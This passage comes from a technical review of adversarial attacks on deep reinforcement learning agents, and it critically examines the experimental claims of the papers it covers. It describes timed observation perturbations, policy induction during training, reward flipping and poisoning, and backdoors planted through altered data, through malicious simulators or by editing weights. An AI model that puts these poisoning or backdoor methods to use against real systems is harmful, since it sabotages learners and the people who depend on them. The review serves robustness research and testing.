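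They ran the attack with several values of β on DQN and A3C agents, in the same five games as the enchanting attack and with a max-norm limit of 0.007. They then plotted reward against attack rate and found the lowest rate at which the reward fell to the level of the uniform attack. The 25% they report as enough to match the uniform attack is an average of these rates, which were found after the runs, and the rate for a single game can be well above or below it.

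The threshold β doesn't enforce the cap Γ, so an attacker with a cap of 250 still attacks 400 times if the gap reaches β at 400 steps. A counter would enforce the cap, but the attacker would then make its 250 attacks on the first 250 of those steps and might have none left for the last points of the game. Choosing β from a recording of undisturbed play doesn't guarantee the attack rate either, because an agent under attack gets into different situations.

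### Why one threshold doesn't suit every agent

For DQN agents, the meaning of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The two agents below rank three actions in the same order, but the Q-values of one are ten times those of the other.

| Q-values | Softmax probabilities at T = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 12, 10, 9 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.80 |

An attacker with β = 0.5 would attack only the agent with the large Q-values. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten makes the Q-values ten times larger, as in this example, but does not change the best way to play. Setting T to 10 for the agent with the large Q-values would bring its gap back to 0.10. If T stays at 1, the same β can select very different shares of the steps in games with small and large rewards.

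Duplicate actions also change the gap. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, point out that Pong has six valid actions but only three distinct effects. If each action in the table had an exact duplicate and the two copies split its probability evenly, the gaps would halve to 0.05 and 0.40, and the attacker with β = 0.5 would attack neither agent. An A3C agent that puts all its probability on moving up, but splits it evenly between two equivalent actions, has a gap of 0.5 instead of 1.

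Even a well-scaled gap between the agent's Q-values is the wrong measure for an attacker who plans to attack again, because those values estimate the return if no further attacks occur.

### Attacking when the agent expects a reward

Kos and Song studied timing on an A3C agent that played Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. They crafted every perturbation with FGSM and ε = 0.001, and compared three ways of doing less work than an attack on every frame:

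- Perturb every tenth frame and leave the others alone.
- Compute a perturbation at every tenth frame and reuse it on the frames in between.
- Perturb a frame only if the agent's own value estimate V(s) for the original frame is above 1.4.

Perturbing every tenth frame did little damage. Reusing each perturbation for ten frames was as effective as computing a new one for each frame, which suggests that a perturbation made for one frame still works on the next few. Reuse saves computation, but the attacker still alters every frame. With the value threshold, the attacker altered only about 120 frames per episode, close to the 125 or so altered by the blind attack on every tenth frame, and the attack was much more effective.

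This comparison is good evidence that timing matters, because the agent, the crafting method and ε were the same and the number of attacks was nearly the same. However, the two attacks may have altered different fractions of the frames. Altering 125 frames at a rate of one in ten implies episodes of about 1,250 frames, but a Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so its length depends on how well the agent plays. The 120 perturbations could be more or less than a tenth of the frames in their episodes.

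According to Schott and colleagues, Kos and Song showed that injecting perturbations less often can reduce computation while the attack stays effective. This combines two separate results. Reusing perturbations reduced computation but not the number of altered frames, and the blind schedule reduced both but was weak. Only the value threshold kept the attack effective with fewer altered frames, and it requires the attacker to compute V(s) at every frame.

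Kos and Song chose the value function to disrupt the agent when it was close to a reward. But a high value doesn't always mean that the next action matters. When the ball has just passed the opponent's paddle, the agent's value is high but none of its actions can change the point. The value may be lower when the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle, though one wrong move then loses the point. The preference gap is designed to detect moments like this second one. Kos and Song tested their rule in one game, and their threshold of 1.4, like β, depends on the scale of the rewards.

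### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the preference gap considers only the current step. In their critical point attack, the attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to estimate what an attack would lead to. At each step, the attacker:

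1. Predicts the state M steps ahead if the agent acts undisturbed.
2. Considers the possible sequences of N forced actions, and predicts the state M steps ahead for each, with the agent choosing its own actions after the first N.
3. Applies a danger function D to both predicted states and takes the absolute difference as the damage.
4. Forces the sequence if the damage exceeds a threshold Δ, and otherwise does nothing and repeats the assessment at the next step.

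The attacker has to write the danger measure, D, for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, D is the car's distance from the centre of the track. Sun and colleagues set N = 1 and M = 3 there, and the attacker tries 200 steering angles and predicts where each would put the car three steps later. In Pong and Breakout, D combines the distance between ball and paddle with the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge, and they set N = 2. They also tried using the task's reward as D, but predictions of the reward became inaccurate over longer horizons.

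Using the absolute difference is a weakness of this method. If an attack would move a car from the edge of the road back to the centre, the damage score is high even though the car would be safer. A signed difference would avoid this.

Their antagonist attack doesn't need a danger function. A second network takes the state as input and outputs a number p and a target action. The attacker forces the agent to take that action if p is above 0.5 and fewer than N attacks have been made in the episode. N is therefore a hard limit, unlike β. The network is trained on the negative of the agent's reward, so training accounts for an attack's effects later in the episode. But the network's input doesn't include the number of attacks already made, so it can't become more selective when only one is left.

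Sun and colleagues report the number of attacked steps each method needed for a similar effect:

| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Strategically-timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not tested | about 80 |

On simulated robots, the antagonist needed one step for Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah. The strategically-timed attack could not run on these tasks because the gap it relies on can be computed only for a finite list of actions. The TORCS comparison therefore used a separately trained A3C agent that could choose between only seven steering angles.

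The TORCS runs also show that a large gap does not always mark a good time to attack. The gap was large on a straight stretch of road, from steps 65 to 95, because the agent could gain more reward there. The critical point attack favoured steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car was unstable and easy to crash. An agent can therefore strongly prefer an action because it earns more reward, even when one wrong choice carries little risk.

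The step counts in the table appear to be for losing one point or one life. In Pong, the strategically-timed attack's 6 steps were 9.0% of the total, and in Breakout its 5 steps were 4.5%, which implies totals of about 67 and 111 steps, much shorter than a full game. Sun and colleagues also describe the antagonist's three steps as falling within one "life cycle". An attacker who needs two steps for each point would need 42 to win a game of Pong, and that is the number to compare with Kos and Song's 120 per episode.

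Sun and colleagues also say that the strategically-timed attack needs 25% of the steps "to attack the same applications". But Lin and colleagues tested neither Breakout nor TORCS, and Sun and colleagues' own measured rates ranged from 4.5% to 20%. Sun and colleagues give no ε. They used Carlini and Wagner's optimiser and relied on it to succeed every time, so the few steps they attacked may have had larger perturbations than those in other studies.

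The number of steps an attacker needs to target also depends on the task. In Hopper, the episode ends when the one-legged robot falls, so a single bad action can lose all the remaining reward. In Pong, play restarts from a neutral position after each point, so the attacker has to attack again.

### Learning when to strike

In Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker is itself a DQN agent with two actions, attacking and doing nothing. An existing method, such as FGSM or PGD, crafts the perturbation. The attacker's reward is the average of two scores:

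- r_s − r_a, where r_s is the share of attacks so far that changed the agent's action and r_a is the share of steps attacked.
- (R_u − r)/(R_u − R_l), which measures how far the agent's accumulated reward r has fallen from an upper bound R_u towards a lower bound R_l.

The attacker is penalized for attacking often but has no fixed cap on the number of attacks. Li and colleagues note that other researchers use opposite timing rules. Some attack when the agent strongly prefers an action, to do more damage, and others attack when its Q-values are nearly equal, to stay hidden.

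Li and colleagues' example from Pong shows that the attack rate alone is a poor guide to the damage. The agent normally scored 17.91. Three attacks reduced its score to −9.38 by attacking 56% of the steps, −8.69 by attacking 15% and −11.44 by attacking 4%. Li and colleagues don't say which timing rule produced which result, so the example doesn't show that one rule is better than another.

With PGD, the learned attacker scored 0.98 in Pong, against 0.87 for the strategically-timed attack and 0.81 for the uniform attack. The learned attacker has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to maximise this score. The uniform attack must have skipped more than half of the steps to score 0.81, because an attacker who strikes at every step has an r_s − r_a of at most zero and can't score above 0.5. It is therefore not the uniform attack of Huang and colleagues, which strikes at every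 step, although Li and colleagues attribute it to them.

The crafting method made a bigger difference than the timing. Replacing PGD with Carlini and Wagner's method reduced the strategically-timed attack's score in Pong from 0.87 to 0.07. Li and colleagues suggest that the score fell because this method produces very small perturbations. Comparing timing rules is therefore of little use unless every rule uses the same perturbations.

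Learned timing also transferred poorly to other games. An attacker trained in Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong. The formula gives the same score to an attacker that does nothing, since the agent normally gets 17.91 points. Li and colleagues see some transfer in the attackers trained in Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, which scored around 0.5 in several other games. But an attacker that struck at every step could also score 0.5, so these results don't show that the attackers had learned anything general about timing.

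### One short window

In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) argue that attacks that perturb scattered critical steps assume an unrealistic attacker. To perturb steps 12, 340 and 871, for example, an attacker needs access to the agent throughout the episode and must be ready to act at any moment. Krish and Rahmati also object that many of these attacks take too long to compute. Their own attack, SequΛ, is limited to perturbing a small number of consecutive steps.

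They report that, in simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, attacks over short windows of consecutive steps could drastically lower the agent's performance and were as effective as attacks on non-consecutive steps. They also found that attacking sporadic key moments sometimes did too little damage.

An attacker who can choose steps freely can also choose consecutive ones, so an ideal attacker of this kind never does worse than an ideal window attacker with the same number of steps. If the two kinds of attack did equally well in tests, either the window restriction makes little difference in these tasks or the scattered attacks were far from the best possible. The first explanation is plausible for robots that must balance, since several pushes in a row can topple a body that would recover from each one alone. Sun and colleagues' critical point attack had already used consecutive steps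 for a similar purpose, since it needed two in a row to make the paddle miss the ball.

Restricting an attack to a window of consecutive steps also makes the search much easier. An episode of 1,000 steps has about 10²³ possible sets of ten steps but only 991 windows of ten. A tester with a simulator that can save and restore states could find the most damaging window, for a given way of crafting perturbations, by trying them all. Trying every set of scattered steps is infeasible, so a tester who finds no damaging schedule can't tell whether one exists.

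### Timed attacks against attacks at every step

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attacker that keeps perturbing the observations but makes each perturbation depend on the earlier ones. The method, AAT, is a transformer, a network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another. It uses three time windows, of 5, 10 and 20 steps in the standard set-up, so that it can both react to the current situation and follow a longer plan.

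AAT learns from 40,000 episodes recorded under other attacks. Two networks estimate a perturbation's advantage A, which is how much better it serves the attacker than usual in that state. Large estimates are often unreliable, so He and colleagues replace A with A/(1 + λ|A|), which stays between −1/λ and 1/λ. During the attack, a network predicts the highest advantage available, and AAT generates a perturbation to match it.

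They compared AAT with FGSM at every step and with three attacks that select their steps. These were the strategically-timed attack, a version of Kos and Song's attack that they call Skip, and EDGE, which finds the important steps using a method for explaining an agent's behaviour. The table gives the average returns of A3C agents when the attacker had full access to the network. Lower returns mean a stronger attack.

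| Game | No attack | FGSM, every step | Skip | Strategically-timed | EDGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 385 | 35 | 32 | 55 | 46 | 8 |
| Pong | 21 | −20 | −19 | −11 | −14 | −21 |
| Chopper Command | 3,864 | 468 | 778 | 1,098 | 906 | 410 |
| Seaquest | 2,857 | 65 | 158 | 222 | 99 | 20 |
| Qbert | 21,840 | 189 | 543 | 569 | 254 | 60 |
| Space Invaders | 1,185 | 136 | 146 | 190 | 189 | 51 |

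The strategically-timed attack did worse than FGSM applied at every step in all six games. Skip also did worse in five of the games and slightly better in Breakout, though the difference in Breakout is within the spread between runs. These results seem to contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that timed attacks can match attacking at every step.

He and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of finding the critical states. But they don't report how many steps the timed attacks perturbed, so the table can't show whether those attacks perturbed the wrong steps or just fewer of them. In Breakout, the strategically-timed attack removed 86% of the return and FGSM removed 91%. The timed attack was much more efficient if it perturbed only a tenth of the steps, but its timing rule helped little if it perturbed most of them. He and colleagues also state an L2 limit of 1.5 for AAT in the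 Atari games but no corresponding limits for the other attacks, so the perturbation sizes may have differed too.

When the attackers had no access to the victim and computed their perturbations on a substitute, the ranking of the attacks changed in Breakout. The A3C agent scored 120 points under FGSM, 90 under Skip, 68 under the strategically-timed attack and 60 under EDGE. In Chopper Command, FGSM remained the strongest of the four. The results for Qbert and Space Invaders are uninformative because almost all the printed numbers are identical to those for full access. This looks like a copying error, since a separate table gives AAT's return against the DQN agent in Qbert as 599 instead of 51.

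### When selective timing is worth testing

A timed attack is the right test when the real attacker would face a similar limit, such as being able to interfere with a vehicle's sensor only while the vehicle passes a certain point. The tester should then enforce that limit with a counter or a fixed window. A threshold on the gap doesn't cap the number of attacks, which would depend on how the agent plays.

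Choosing when to attack can also reveal an agent's weak points. The critical point attack on the racing car showed that one wrong steering command near a corner could cause a crash, so a designer would know where to add a safeguard. An attack at every step would show that the car crashes, but not which perturbations caused it.

Showing that a timing rule works requires comparing it with a blind attack that uses the same number of steps, the same ε and the same crafting method. Kos and Song came close, comparing attacks with 120 and 125 perturbations. However, their blind attack followed only one schedule, perturbing every tenth frame, and testing a set of random schedules would show how much of the advantage could be luck. Attacking fewer frames may also fail to hide the attacker from a good detector. One that He and colleagues tested caught 69% of the frames altered by the strategically-timed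 attack in Pong.

Selective timing weakens the test only if the claim is that an agent withstands any perturbation up to ε. An agent may survive because the timing rule missed the dangerous moment or because β didn't suit its Q-values. In tests by He and colleagues, a DQN agent trained to resist attacks scored 17.88 in Pong without an attack and 15.12 under the strategically-timed attack, which would have made it look robust. It scored 16.08 under FGSM at every step, but −4.67 under PA-AD, the learned attack that plans for the whole episode. Attacking more steps wasn't enough to reveal the weakness in this case, and the tester also needed a stronger method for choosing the perturbations.

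Matching the uniform attack with fewer steps is a modest achievement if the uniform attack is weak, or if both attacks drive the score to its minimum. Lin and colleagues' plots of reward against attack rate are more informative than the 25% figure they took from them, because the plots show how much reward the agent loses at each rate. If reward falls steeply at low attack rates, a few mistakes are enough to ruin the episode. If it falls steadily all the way to a 100% attack rate, the agent recovers between attacks and the attacker gains little from choosing when to attack.

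## Attacks during training and the policy induction attack

Perturbing a trained agent's observations usually stops affecting its behaviour soon after the attack ends, because the agent's policy hasn't changed. If the agent is still learning, false observations can shape its behaviour long after the attack ends. The policy induction attack, which Behzadan and Munir proposed in January 2017, tries to exploit this. Their experiment showed that an agent lost at Pong while under attack, but not whether it had learned a losing policy.

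### What the attacker can do and what it knows

The attacker can change only what the learner observes, which in a video game means the pixels but not the score. It can't change the learner's weights, reward function or training procedure. Each perturbation must stay below a limit ε but may fall anywhere on the screen. Outside games, Behzadan and Munir imagine an attacker who rearranges objects or shines a laser pointer on certain areas. In either case, the attacker must make the change before the learner samples its environment, by acting faster than the learner, predicting the next state or delaying that state's arrival.

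The attacker knows the format of the learner's inputs, its reward function and roughly how often it refreshes its target network. If the reward function is secret, the attacker can try to infer it from the learner's behaviour. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the exact architecture, though the type of input gives a good hint about the architecture. Behzadan and Munir later wrote in their 2018 survey that the attacker knows the architecture, which is a stronger assumption. In both versions, the attacker also observes every state, action and reward during training.

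### How the attack is meant to shift what the agent learns

Before the learner starts, the attacker trains a DQN of its own on a reward that expresses its goal. The result is the adversarial policy, π_adv. The attacker also creates a replica of the learner's network with random starting weights. Then, at each step of the learner's training, the attacker:

1. Observes the learner's state, action and reward, and the state that follows.
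2. Looks up the action that π_adv would take in that next state.
3. Uses the replica to find a perturbation that gives this action the highest Q-value there.
4. Shows the learner the perturbed state, and trains the replica on the same experience.

The attacker can't see the target network's weights, so it crafts perturbations on the replica and depends on them transferring to the target. Tretschk and colleagues later pursued a similar goal against agents that had finished training.

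The perturbed screen misleads the learner's next action and also enters the replay memory as the next state s′, where it affects the training target, r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′). Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the highest estimated value in the next state is 0.5, so the target is 0.495. If the perturbation raises the highest value to 0.8, the target becomes 0.792, and the learner raises its estimate of the value of the action it just took, although nothing in the game has improved.

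However, a perturbation that induces the attacker's chosen action doesn't always raise the target. Suppose the attacker wants down, and the target network assigns the unperturbed next state values of 0.5 for up, 0.3 for standing still and 0.2 for down. One perturbation might raise the value of down to 0.8, which gives a target of 0.792. Another might lower the other two values to 0.1 and leave down at 0.2, which gives a target of 0.198. Both make down the first choice, but the first makes the learner's previous action look better than it was, while the second makes it look worse.

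The update also changes the value of the action the learner took before the perturbed screen appeared, not the value of down on that screen. To teach a policy this way, the attacker would have to raise the target whenever the learner had just taken an action that π_adv would choose, and lower it otherwise. The published procedure doesn't use the learner's last action to compute the perturbation.

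Behzadan and Munir argue that the learner will prefer a particular action if the attacker minimises the squared difference between the target and the learner's estimate for that action. But a small difference only means that the estimate is close to the target. If an action's estimate and target are both 0.1, the difference is zero, but the learner will still prefer an action with an estimate of 0.5.

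Replay also makes the attack harder. The memory stores the perturbed screen but not its value, so the learner recomputes the target each time it draws the record. A perturbation made for the current network must therefore still work on later versions of it.

### What the Pong experiment measured

Behzadan and Munir trained a DQN to play Pong against a simple computer opponent, using stacks of four 80 by 80 greyscale screens as input. Without an attack, the DQN took about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time, and two weeks to win more than 80%.

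They first checked whether an attacker could induce chosen actions in a network that was still training. They saved copies of the target network at intervals, drew 100 pairs of successive states from the replay memory, and tried to make each copy select a random action instead of the one it ranked highest. The saliency map method succeeded every time. The success rate of FGSM with a fixed perturbation limit fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations of training.

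Behzadan and Munir then trained a second network with a similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the perturbations made for the first network also affected the second. This supports the use of a replica, but the similar architecture made transfer easier than it would be for an attacker who has to guess the target's architecture. They also don't say whether "affect" means that the second network took the attacker's chosen action, which policy induction requires, or only that it changed its action.

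In the main experiment, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so π_adv was a policy for losing the game. The attacker perturbed every observation with the saliency map method, using a replica that trained alongside the learner. The learner's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed DQN and stayed low. Behzadan and Munir concluded that DQNs are vulnerable to policy induction.

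But they measured the reward while the attack was running and the learner was acting on perturbed screens. An attacker who can induce a losing action at most steps can make any agent lose, even one whose weights never change. They acknowledge that the attack relies on this direct control. As training goes on, the learner takes fewer random actions and becomes more likely to do what the perturbed screen induces.

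A losing policy is also a poor target for testing the claim that an attacker can induce any policy they choose. A DQN that has learned nothing loses at Pong too, so the reward doesn't show whether the learner has adopted π_adv or failed to learn. A better target would be hard to reach by accident, such as winning while keeping the paddle in the upper half of the screen whenever the ball is far away.

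The learner's true rewards also hinder the attacker. Suppose the induced action makes the learner miss the ball, and the attacker raises the next state's value to 0.8 to hide the damage. The target is −1 + 0.792 = −0.208. An action that keeps the rally going, with an unaltered next value of 0.5, has a target of 0.495. The learner therefore learns that the induced action was bad on the screen it saw. As the learner's network adapts, the attacker needs new perturbations to induce the same action. An attacker who keeps up can keep making the learner lose without the learner ever learning to prefer losing actions on ordinary screens.

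*Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, September 2017) presents the same experiment as a case study. It gives the DQN a vulnerability score of 1/12, or 0.083, because the DQN's reward diverged from the undisturbed curve after 12 epochs. The paper defines vulnerability as the inverse of the attacker's lowest cost for doing the greatest possible damage. The divergence marks only when damage began under one particular attack, so 1/12 doesn't measure vulnerability as the paper defines it.

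### The test with the attack switched off

To find out what the learner has learned, a tester would save copies of it at intervals during training and let each copy play without perturbations, random exploration or further learning. The tester would record the return and how often the copy takes the action that π_adv would take. The tester would also need two other agents for comparison, one trained undisturbed for the same number of steps and one trained under untargeted perturbations of the same size.

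| Behaviour with the attack off | What the attack did |
|---|---|
| Plays about as well as the undisturbed agent | Misled the learner at each step without changing its policy much |
| Plays badly, but follows π_adv no more often than the agent trained under untargeted perturbations | Damaged the learning |
| Follows π_adv far more often than either comparison agent | Induced the attacker's policy |

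With three actions, an agent that acts at random will agree with π_adv about a third of the time, so the tester should count agreement only on screens where π_adv and a normal, well-trained policy choose differently.

The tester could also let the learner continue training without the attack and see whether it returns to normal play. In their September paper, Behzadan and Munir point out that an attack has a lasting effect if it drives a system into a region that the system then tends towards by itself. An attack wouldn't meet this standard if the learner dropped the attacker's policy as soon as clean training resumed.

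### Perturbing only some of the observations

An attacker may not manage to perturb every observation in a training run of millions of steps. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, December 2017) studied an attacker who perturbs each observation with probability p. This time the attacker had the learner's current weights and used untargeted FGSM with a limit of 0.004, so it was not trying to induce a particular policy. The learners were DQNs playing Breakout and Pong, and the attacks began when they were at or near their best performance.

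At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the learners' returns fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. At p = 0.8 and p = 1.0, they didn't recover within the experiment. Behzadan and Munir write in their abstract that DQN agents can recover from noncontiguous attacks, meaning attacks that skip some observations, but an attack with p = 0.8 also skips some. In their conclusion, they more carefully limit recovery to values of p below some threshold, which could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

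They suggest that recovery begins once the replay memory contains enough perturbed screens for the random training batches to represent them. This could explain why recovery is delayed, but not why the learner never recovered at p = 0.8. A higher p fills the memory with perturbed screens faster, so recovery should have come sooner. The share of clean records may matter more. Each record contains two observations, s and s′, and if the attacker perturbs each independently, both are clean with probability (1 − p)². This leaves 64% of records clean at p = 0.2 and 36% at p = 0.4, but only 4% at p = 0.8 and none at p = 1.0. The experiments don't test either explanation.

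In this study, Behzadan and Munir did test the learners with the attack off. Those trained at p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 played almost as well as the original agents, while those trained at p = 0.8 and p = 1.0 played much worse. Perturbing observations during training can therefore do damage that outlasts the attack. In the terms of the table above, this is damaged learning, because there was no π_adv for the learners to follow. Behzadan and Munir describe the result as consistent with their January paper, although they measured no returns with the attack off in that paper.

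An attack too weak to ruin the learner can make it more robust. When the attacker perturbed every observation after training, the agents that had trained under attack did better than those that had trained undisturbed. Learners that explored by sometimes acting at random lost less during the attack, while those that explored by adding noise to their network's weights recovered in fewer iterations. A 2018 survey by the same authors summarises another of their studies, in which agents with noisy weights resisted attacks better both during and after training, so it isn't clear which method is safer.

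### Flipping rewards

Some attackers can change the reward itself, so they don't have to work against it. The 2018 survey distinguishes two ways of tampering with a learner's experience: injecting new records that change the mix of its training data, and modifying records of real events, as reward flipping does.

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested training-time attacks on agents that defend a simulated computer network of 32 machines and 48 links. An intruder spread from machine to machine towards a critical server, and the agent could isolate machines, reconnect them or move the server. Without an attack on its training, a double DQN agent learned to save 21 machines, and an A3C agent learned to save 20.

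Whenever the DQN drew a batch of experiences to train on, the attacker computed how strongly the training loss depended on each reward and flipped the sign of the reward whose reversal would raise the loss most. The attacker could tamper with at most 5% of the agent's experiences overall and one to five per training iteration. The loss rose, and learning sometimes slowed considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions.

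The attacker's objective probably explains part of this. If an attacker flips the sign of 5% of the rewards at random, the average reward for any action is 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. All rewards shrink by the same proportion, so the best policy stays the same. To change the policy, an attacker would have to concentrate its flips on the actions it wants the learner to avoid or adopt. Han and colleagues' attacker chose flips that raised the loss, and a high loss slows learning without steering the learner towards any other policy.

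A 5% limit may also be much less restrictive in other tasks. The network agent receives a reward at every step, based on the state of the machines. In Pong, most rewards are zero, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. If a point is scored once every 50 steps, only 2% of the records contain a non-zero reward. An attacker with a 5% budget could flip all of them, rewarding the learner for losing points and penalizing it for winning them.

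Han and colleagues also let the attacker falsify the learner's observations by reporting one healthy machine as compromised and one compromised machine as healthy. When the attacker had access to the learner's network and could choose any machines, this attack reduced the average number of machines saved from 21 to 3.3 for the DQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. The attack was weaker but still effective when the attacker could falsify only two fixed machines of each kind, or when it acted only in the first three steps of each episode. Using substitute models instead of the learner's own network made the attack only slightly less effective.

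The reward attack altered at most 5% of the experiences, while the observation attack could alter all of them, so the results don't show that false observations are inherently more harmful than false rewards. Han and colleagues also don't say whether the false observations continued while they counted the machines saved. If so, the doubt about the Pong curve applies here too.

Conversely, in what they call a preliminary result, they found that a defender made training much less vulnerable to false observations by raising positive rewards by 5%.

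### Poisoning rewards towards a chosen policy

Later researchers classify training-time attacks by what the attacker corrupts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks on rewards, on actions after the agent chooses them but before they take effect, and on the environment's dynamics (the rules that determine the next state). Some attackers know these dynamics, and others must learn them by interacting with the environment.

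For rewards, the goal of inducing a chosen policy now has a precise definition. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, consider a learner that trains for T episodes while an attacker alters the rewards it receives. The cost of the attack is the sum of all the absolute changes:

C = Σ |r − r̂|

where r is the true reward and r̂ the altered one, summed over every step of every episode. The attacker succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. So both the cost per episode and the share of failures must shrink towards zero as training gets longer. An environment counts as attackable, for a given target policy, if such an attack exists against every "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy also shrinks towards zero.

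This definition avoids the ambiguity of the Pong experiment. The agent chooses its actions from its observations, which this attacker does not alter. If the agent takes the target actions, it does so because its policy has changed.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which numerical features describe each combination of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. They prove that an environment is attackable exactly when the attacker can find altered rewards meeting three conditions. The target policy must be strictly better than any alternative in every state it visits, the rewards for following it must be unchanged, and the altered rewards must stay within the model's normal bounds. A standard optimisation method can check whether such rewards exist.

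A choice between two actions shows why some environments are harder to attack. Action x earns 0.8 and action y earns 0.4, and the attacker wants the learner to choose y. If the two rewards are independent, the attacker can report a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries x. The learner soon settles on y, and the attacker then has to alter the reward only when the learner occasionally tries x. Now suppose the reward is always 0.8 times a single feature, which is 1 for x and 0.5 for y. The attacker may change the multiplier but must keep y's reward at 0.4, which requires a multiplier of 0.8, so x still earns 0.8 and looks better. To keep the learner on y, the attacker would have to continue altering rewards throughout training.

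Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such environments intrinsically robust because the environment itself protects even a learner with no defence. They also approximated deep reinforcement learning environments by linear ones, using features a network had learned, and found that environments their test classified as robust were much harder to poison than those it classified as attackable. The proof covers the linear approximation and may not hold for the original environment. It also assumes an attacker who knows that environment fully.

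### Backdoors, and success that the return can't show

A backdoor attack has a narrower goal than policy induction. The attacker wants the agent to take a chosen action when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations, and to behave normally otherwise. *TrojDRL* (2019) showed that an attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor in a deep reinforcement learning agent by altering a tiny share of the training data and modifying the rewards, without affecting the agent's reward on normal inputs.

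Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, define success with two measurements, both taken on the trained policy:

- Attack success depends on how rarely the agent fails to take the target action when the trigger is present, averaged over states. If actions are continuous, such as a motor command, the measure is the distance between the agent's action and the target.
- Stealth depends on how close the poisoned agent's expected return is to that of an agent trained normally, with both in the original environment and no trigger.

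The budget is the poisoning rate β, the proportion of states during training in which the trigger appears. Testing stealth requires comparing a poisoned agent with a normal one while the attack is off, which the Pong experiment did not do. Low reward would count as a failure here because it would reveal the attack, whereas Behzadan and Munir presented it as proof of success.

Earlier backdoor attacks relied on changing the agent's rewards or at least seeing them. Rathbun and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the simulator in which the victim trains its agent. Many robot simulators only receive actions and return states, and the victim computes the rewards separately. The attack, Daze, leaves the rewards unaltered but changes what some actions lead to when the trigger is present, so that ignoring the target action leaves the agent worse off. The agent learns from these rewards that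 the target action is the best one available, whereas the learner in the Pong attack learned from unaltered rewards that the induced action was bad.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy optimal in the altered simulator also achieves success and stealth, provided that acting at random is never optimal in the task. A trained network only approximates an optimal policy, so they tested Daze on simulated robots and Atari games. They report that it matched or outperformed earlier attacks that had more access. A backdoor carried over from the simulator to a real wheeled robot, which crossed an intersection safely without the trigger and crashed when the trigger was present. They describe this as the first backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent shown to work on real robotic hardware.

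### Counting the budget of a training run

Training-time budgets use several units, and the same percentage can mean very different things. In a run of one million steps, p = 0.2 means about 200,000 altered observations, while a 5% limit on rewards means 50,000 altered rewards. Changing a reward from 1 to −1 counts as 2 in the measure of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, so 50,000 such flips would total 100,000. That total doubles when the run doubles in length, so an attack that alters a fixed 5% of the experiences does not meet their definition of a cheap attack.

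The meaning of ε also varies between papers. For Behzadan and Munir, it limits the size of a perturbation. For Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, it is the margin by which the target policy beats the alternatives. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), it is the share of time steps at which the agent receives a corrupted reward. The attacker in that paper tries to lower the agent's return without forcing any particular policy, and incurs a penalty for exceeding its budget instead of facing a hard cap.

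Researchers have also reduced the number of records an attacker needs to poison. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), BadRL poisons only the training states that influence the policy most, while SleeperNets waits until the agent has finished a stretch of experience before choosing which parts to alter. The reasoning is similar to that of timed attacks on trained agents, but the two methods need different access. A malicious simulator has to decide on each change as training runs, while SleeperNets needs access to the stored data, which Rathbun and colleagues say often means running malware on the victim's machine. An attack that poisons fewer records may therefore be harder to carry out. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* also limits the attacker to manipulating only some of the agent's inputs, a restriction common in real robots.

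An agent can have a backdoor even if the poisoning rate is zero. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents two attacks tested on six Atari games. TrojanentRL hides the backdoor in the software component that stores the agent's experience during training. InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained agent and uses no training data. Because no percentage of altered data describes an attack like this, a tester has to state which parts of the system the attacker can reach and when.

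## Measuring success across episodes

Low reward is a success for some attackers and a failure for others, such as one planting a backdoor. The metric a tester should use therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and researchers mostly choose among six.

| Measure | Goal it fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | Forcing single actions | Whether the new action had a different effect |
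| Fall in return | Lowering the agent's reward | How far the return could fall, and how far plain noise would lower it |
| Return against attack rate | Lowering the reward with few attacks | The size of each perturbation |
| Share of trials reaching a target | Bringing the agent to a chosen state | How often the agent gets there by itself |
| Reward gained for the attacker | A substitute objective | How much of that reward the agent earns anyway |
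| Learning curve under attack | Disrupting an agent that is still learning | What the agent has learned |

### Changed actions

Kos and Song checked by hand what each action in Pong does and found duplicates. If the six actions form three pairs, an attack that swaps the agent's action for one of the other five at random will pick its duplicate a fifth of the time, and the paddle will move as it would have without the attack.

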